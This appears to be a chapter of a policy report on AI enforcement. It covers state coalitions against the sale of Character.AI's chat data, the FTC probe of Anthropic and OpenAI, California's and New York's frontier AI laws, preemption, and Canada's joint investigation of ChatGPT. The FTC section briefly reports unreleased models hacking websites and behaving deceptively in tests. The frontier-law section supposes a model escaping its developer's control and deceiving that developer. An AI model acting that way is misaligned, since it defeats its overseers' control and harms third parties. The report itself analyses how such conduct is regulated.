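A much larger group formed over Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. Its owner filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Two days later, a coalition of states notified the court that any sale would have to address child safety and privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

Character.AI planned to auction its platform along with users' chat histories. The data came from more than 21 million American accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. It linked each chat to a user's profile and included risk scores for users the company had flagged. On 24 November, California's attorney general announced that 42 attorneys general had asked the court to reject the sale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026). They pointed out that the company had promised not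 to sell personal information. Constantin's *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (2026) reports that the only bidder the company had disclosed was created a day before it was selected.

The 42 represented 41 states and the District of Columbia, all named in Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. They include California and New York but not Arizona, Iowa, Montana or Nebraska, four of the eight states that had sued OpenAI in October. Each state decides case by case which coalition to join.

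Character.AI announced in early December that a buyer had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. It said user data would move to the buyer, except the accounts and data of people under 18. Adults' chats were still part of the sale, but the exclusion addresses one of the states' main objections. The states were not solely responsible for it, since the company had its own reasons to make the sale acceptable to the court.

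This case was easier to coordinate than the suits against OpenAI because a single federal court was handling the bankruptcy and the auction date set a deadline. A company that isn't bankrupt has no such deadline and can spend years contesting the same complaints.

### The FTC's investigation

The FTC's October demands were each more than 50 pages long. The agency sought documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). It was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law after several unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests.

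On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) reports in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* that the agency said individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands but did not name them. More organisations were due to receive demands. These demands are investigative steps and do not mean that the agency has found a violation.

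The FTC can compel evidence but has weaker powers to punish. As Dishman explains, it generally can't seek a civil penalty for a first violation of the ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Most cases end in a consent decree, a settlement in which the company accepts continuing duties. If the company breaks the decree, the agency can then seek penalties, as it did with Facebook. If this investigation follows the usual pattern, Anthropic and OpenAI are more likely to face new duties than large fines.

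Political influence is another concern. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a government group on advanced AI. Anthropic warned investors that it would probably continue to receive disproportionate government scrutiny, and the demand for testimony came on the day it was pitching them its stock market listing. The timing does not prove unfair treatment, especially as OpenAI also received a subpoena. If the FTC singled out one company or dropped a justified case for political reasons, the states could still act independently.

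### California's and New York's frontier laws

Consumer protection law addresses AI safety indirectly, through what companies tell consumers and how they treat them. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses it directly. The Act applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must also submit summaries to the state of their assessments of risks from using models internally. The Act therefore covers some unreleased models, which the EU's AI Act may not cover.

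Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But the definition of an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. If a model escaped its developer's control and hacked another company without hurting anyone, the incident would probably have to qualify on other grounds, such as the model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

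New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, has similar aims and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial services department.

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Who can sue for a penalty | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
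| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

These penalties are small for a frontier provider and far below the AI Act's maximum for a large one. Penalties under ordinary state law can also be higher. According to Citron, California once threatened app developers with penalties of $2,500 for each download by a Californian. At that rate, 100,000 downloads would cost a developer $250 million.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the California law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI disputed this. It is unclear whether California's attorney general has brought any case under the law.

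### Whether federal law should replace state law

Congress can override state laws by passing a federal law, which is called preemption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directed officials to use federal broadband money as leverage. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state laws that unduly burden AI development. It is unclear how much of that request Congress has taken up.

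The case for uniformity is strongest for frontier models. A developer that trains one model for the whole country may have to follow the strictest state's rules everywhere, so voters in Texas can end up subject to choices made by California officials they did not elect. Dishman also argues that attorneys general are generalists who may lack the technical expertise to set national policy. Complying with different reporting deadlines and definitions can take up safety staff's time without making any model safer.

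Supporters of state laws reply that states often act when the federal government won't, and that others can copy what works. Citron gives the example of state lawsuits against banks for sharing customers' data, which helped persuade Congress to adopt national privacy rules in 1999. If Congress had barred the states from acting, it would have lacked the evidence from those lawsuits and faced less pressure to adopt the rules.

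A federal ban on state rules would leave a gap if it imposed no safety duties of its own, while a strong national standard could protect everyone. A national standard can also have more than one enforcer. The federal law on children's online privacy, for example, sets one standard but lets state attorneys general sue under it. A federal frontier AI law built this way would spare companies conflicting duties, and states could enforce it even if federal agencies did not act.

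The October suits against OpenAI would probably survive a law like the one the White House proposed, because the proposal would leave general consumer protection law to the states. The demands for limits on self-improving models would be more vulnerable, because those limits would regulate AI development.

### Duplicate cases and no duty to act

OpenAI has to win in all nine state courts to avoid liability to any of these states, whereas under the GDPR it would mainly have to persuade the Irish authority. The American arrangement makes it much harder for a provider to benefit from one friendly regulator, but OpenAI has to pay for nine defences.

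A company's location still gives some states extra influence. OpenAI is registered in Delaware and based in California, so both states' attorneys general had a say in its 2025 restructuring. They did not oppose the plan after OpenAI accepted conditions, including one that a safety committee could halt a model's release. The states that sued in October had no comparable role.

The larger weakness is that nobody has to bring a case. A European data protection authority must handle a valid complaint, and the complainant can go to court if it doesn't. An American attorney general can usually decline without giving reasons. Voters elect 43 of the 50 state attorneys general, and harm to children is an issue any of them can explain in a campaign. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon may have no victims to complain about it until someone uses the weapon. If California's attorney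 general decides not to pursue such a case under the state's frontier law, no other state can enforce that law.

### Canada's joint investigation of ChatGPT

Canada also divides privacy enforcement between authorities, and four of them investigated OpenAI together. The federal privacy commissioner opened a case in April 2023 after a complaint. In May the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined the commissioner in a new investigation to share expertise and avoid duplicate work for themselves and OpenAI.

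According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), the investigators interviewed employees, some at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco, and tested ChatGPT as users in a laboratory between November 2023 and May 2024. OpenAI objected that it had no establishment in Canada and had not released ChatGPT there before 30 November 2022. The authorities replied that OpenAI's business with Canadians created a sufficient connection to Canada.

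In May 2026, after three years, the authorities concluded that OpenAI had broken privacy law when it first trained ChatGPT, because it had collected too much personal data and had not obtained valid consent. No comparable EU ruling on OpenAI is known to be in force.

The four authorities still disagreed about whether OpenAI had done enough to correct the problems, because each applied a different law. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT* sets out the results.

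| Authority | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Federal | Conditionally resolved |
| Quebec | Conditionally resolved on three issues, unresolved on consent |
| British Columbia | Unresolved |
| Alberta | Unresolved |

The privacy commissioners of British Columbia and Alberta found that models based on data scraped from the internet violate their provinces' consent rules. OpenAI can therefore satisfy the federal commissioner and still breach British Columbia's rules. The European Data Protection Board could settle such a disagreement by vote, but Canada has no equivalent body.

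OpenAI had by then retired the early models and introduced a tool that masks names, telephone numbers and other personal details in training data. It also promised further changes within three to six months, including a warning to people who use ChatGPT without an account that OpenAI may train on their chats. It must send the authorities quarterly reports until it has kept these promises. The federal commissioner can't order OpenAI to follow the recommendations. The provincial authorities can issue orders, but the published outcome relies on recommendations and OpenAI's commitments.

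The investigation covered only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 before the report came out. Working jointly saved the four authorities from each investigating the same facts, but the investigation still took three years, about the median for Ireland's large technology cases.

### Networks of regulators and testing institutes

Britain and Australia investigated Clearview together on a similar voluntary basis. The Global Privacy Assembly, a group of more than 130 data protection and privacy authorities, helps its members find such partners. It adopts resolutions on subjects such as generative AI and has an arrangement that lets participating authorities share confidential information if their national laws allow it. It can't investigate a company or settle a dispute between members, so each authority has to use any shared evidence to build its own case.

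Governments have a separate network for testing advanced AI. Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, launched it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It has since been renamed to emphasise measurement and evaluation. Its members compare test methods and have run joint exercises. In late 2024, the British and American institutes also jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release.

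| Form of cooperation | Share confidential evidence | Test a model | Compel a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| American states | Yes, by agreement | Possible, but states may lack specialists | Each state can demand evidence and sue |
| Canada's joint investigation | Yes, among the four authorities | Yes, tested as users | Provinces can issue orders; the federal office can only recommend changes |
| Global Privacy Assembly | Between participating members, if national law allows | No | No |
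| Network of AI institutes | Only as members' laws and agreements with developers allow | Yes, through its members | No |

The institutes have the technical skill that most regulators lack, but their network has no right to access developers' models. If a developer refuses to submit a model, as Anthropic reportedly did in Britain, membership in the network doesn't give the British institute the power to require it.

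The EU's AI Office takes part in the network and, unlike the network itself, can demand access to a model on the EU market. Suppose it learned from a developer's confidential answers that a model had also broken into systems in Britain. Article 78 of the AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with regulatory authorities outside the EU if they have a suitable confidentiality arrangement. The British institute has specialists who could interpret the evidence, but it tests models and does not regulate them, so it might not qualify to receive it even with such an arrangement.
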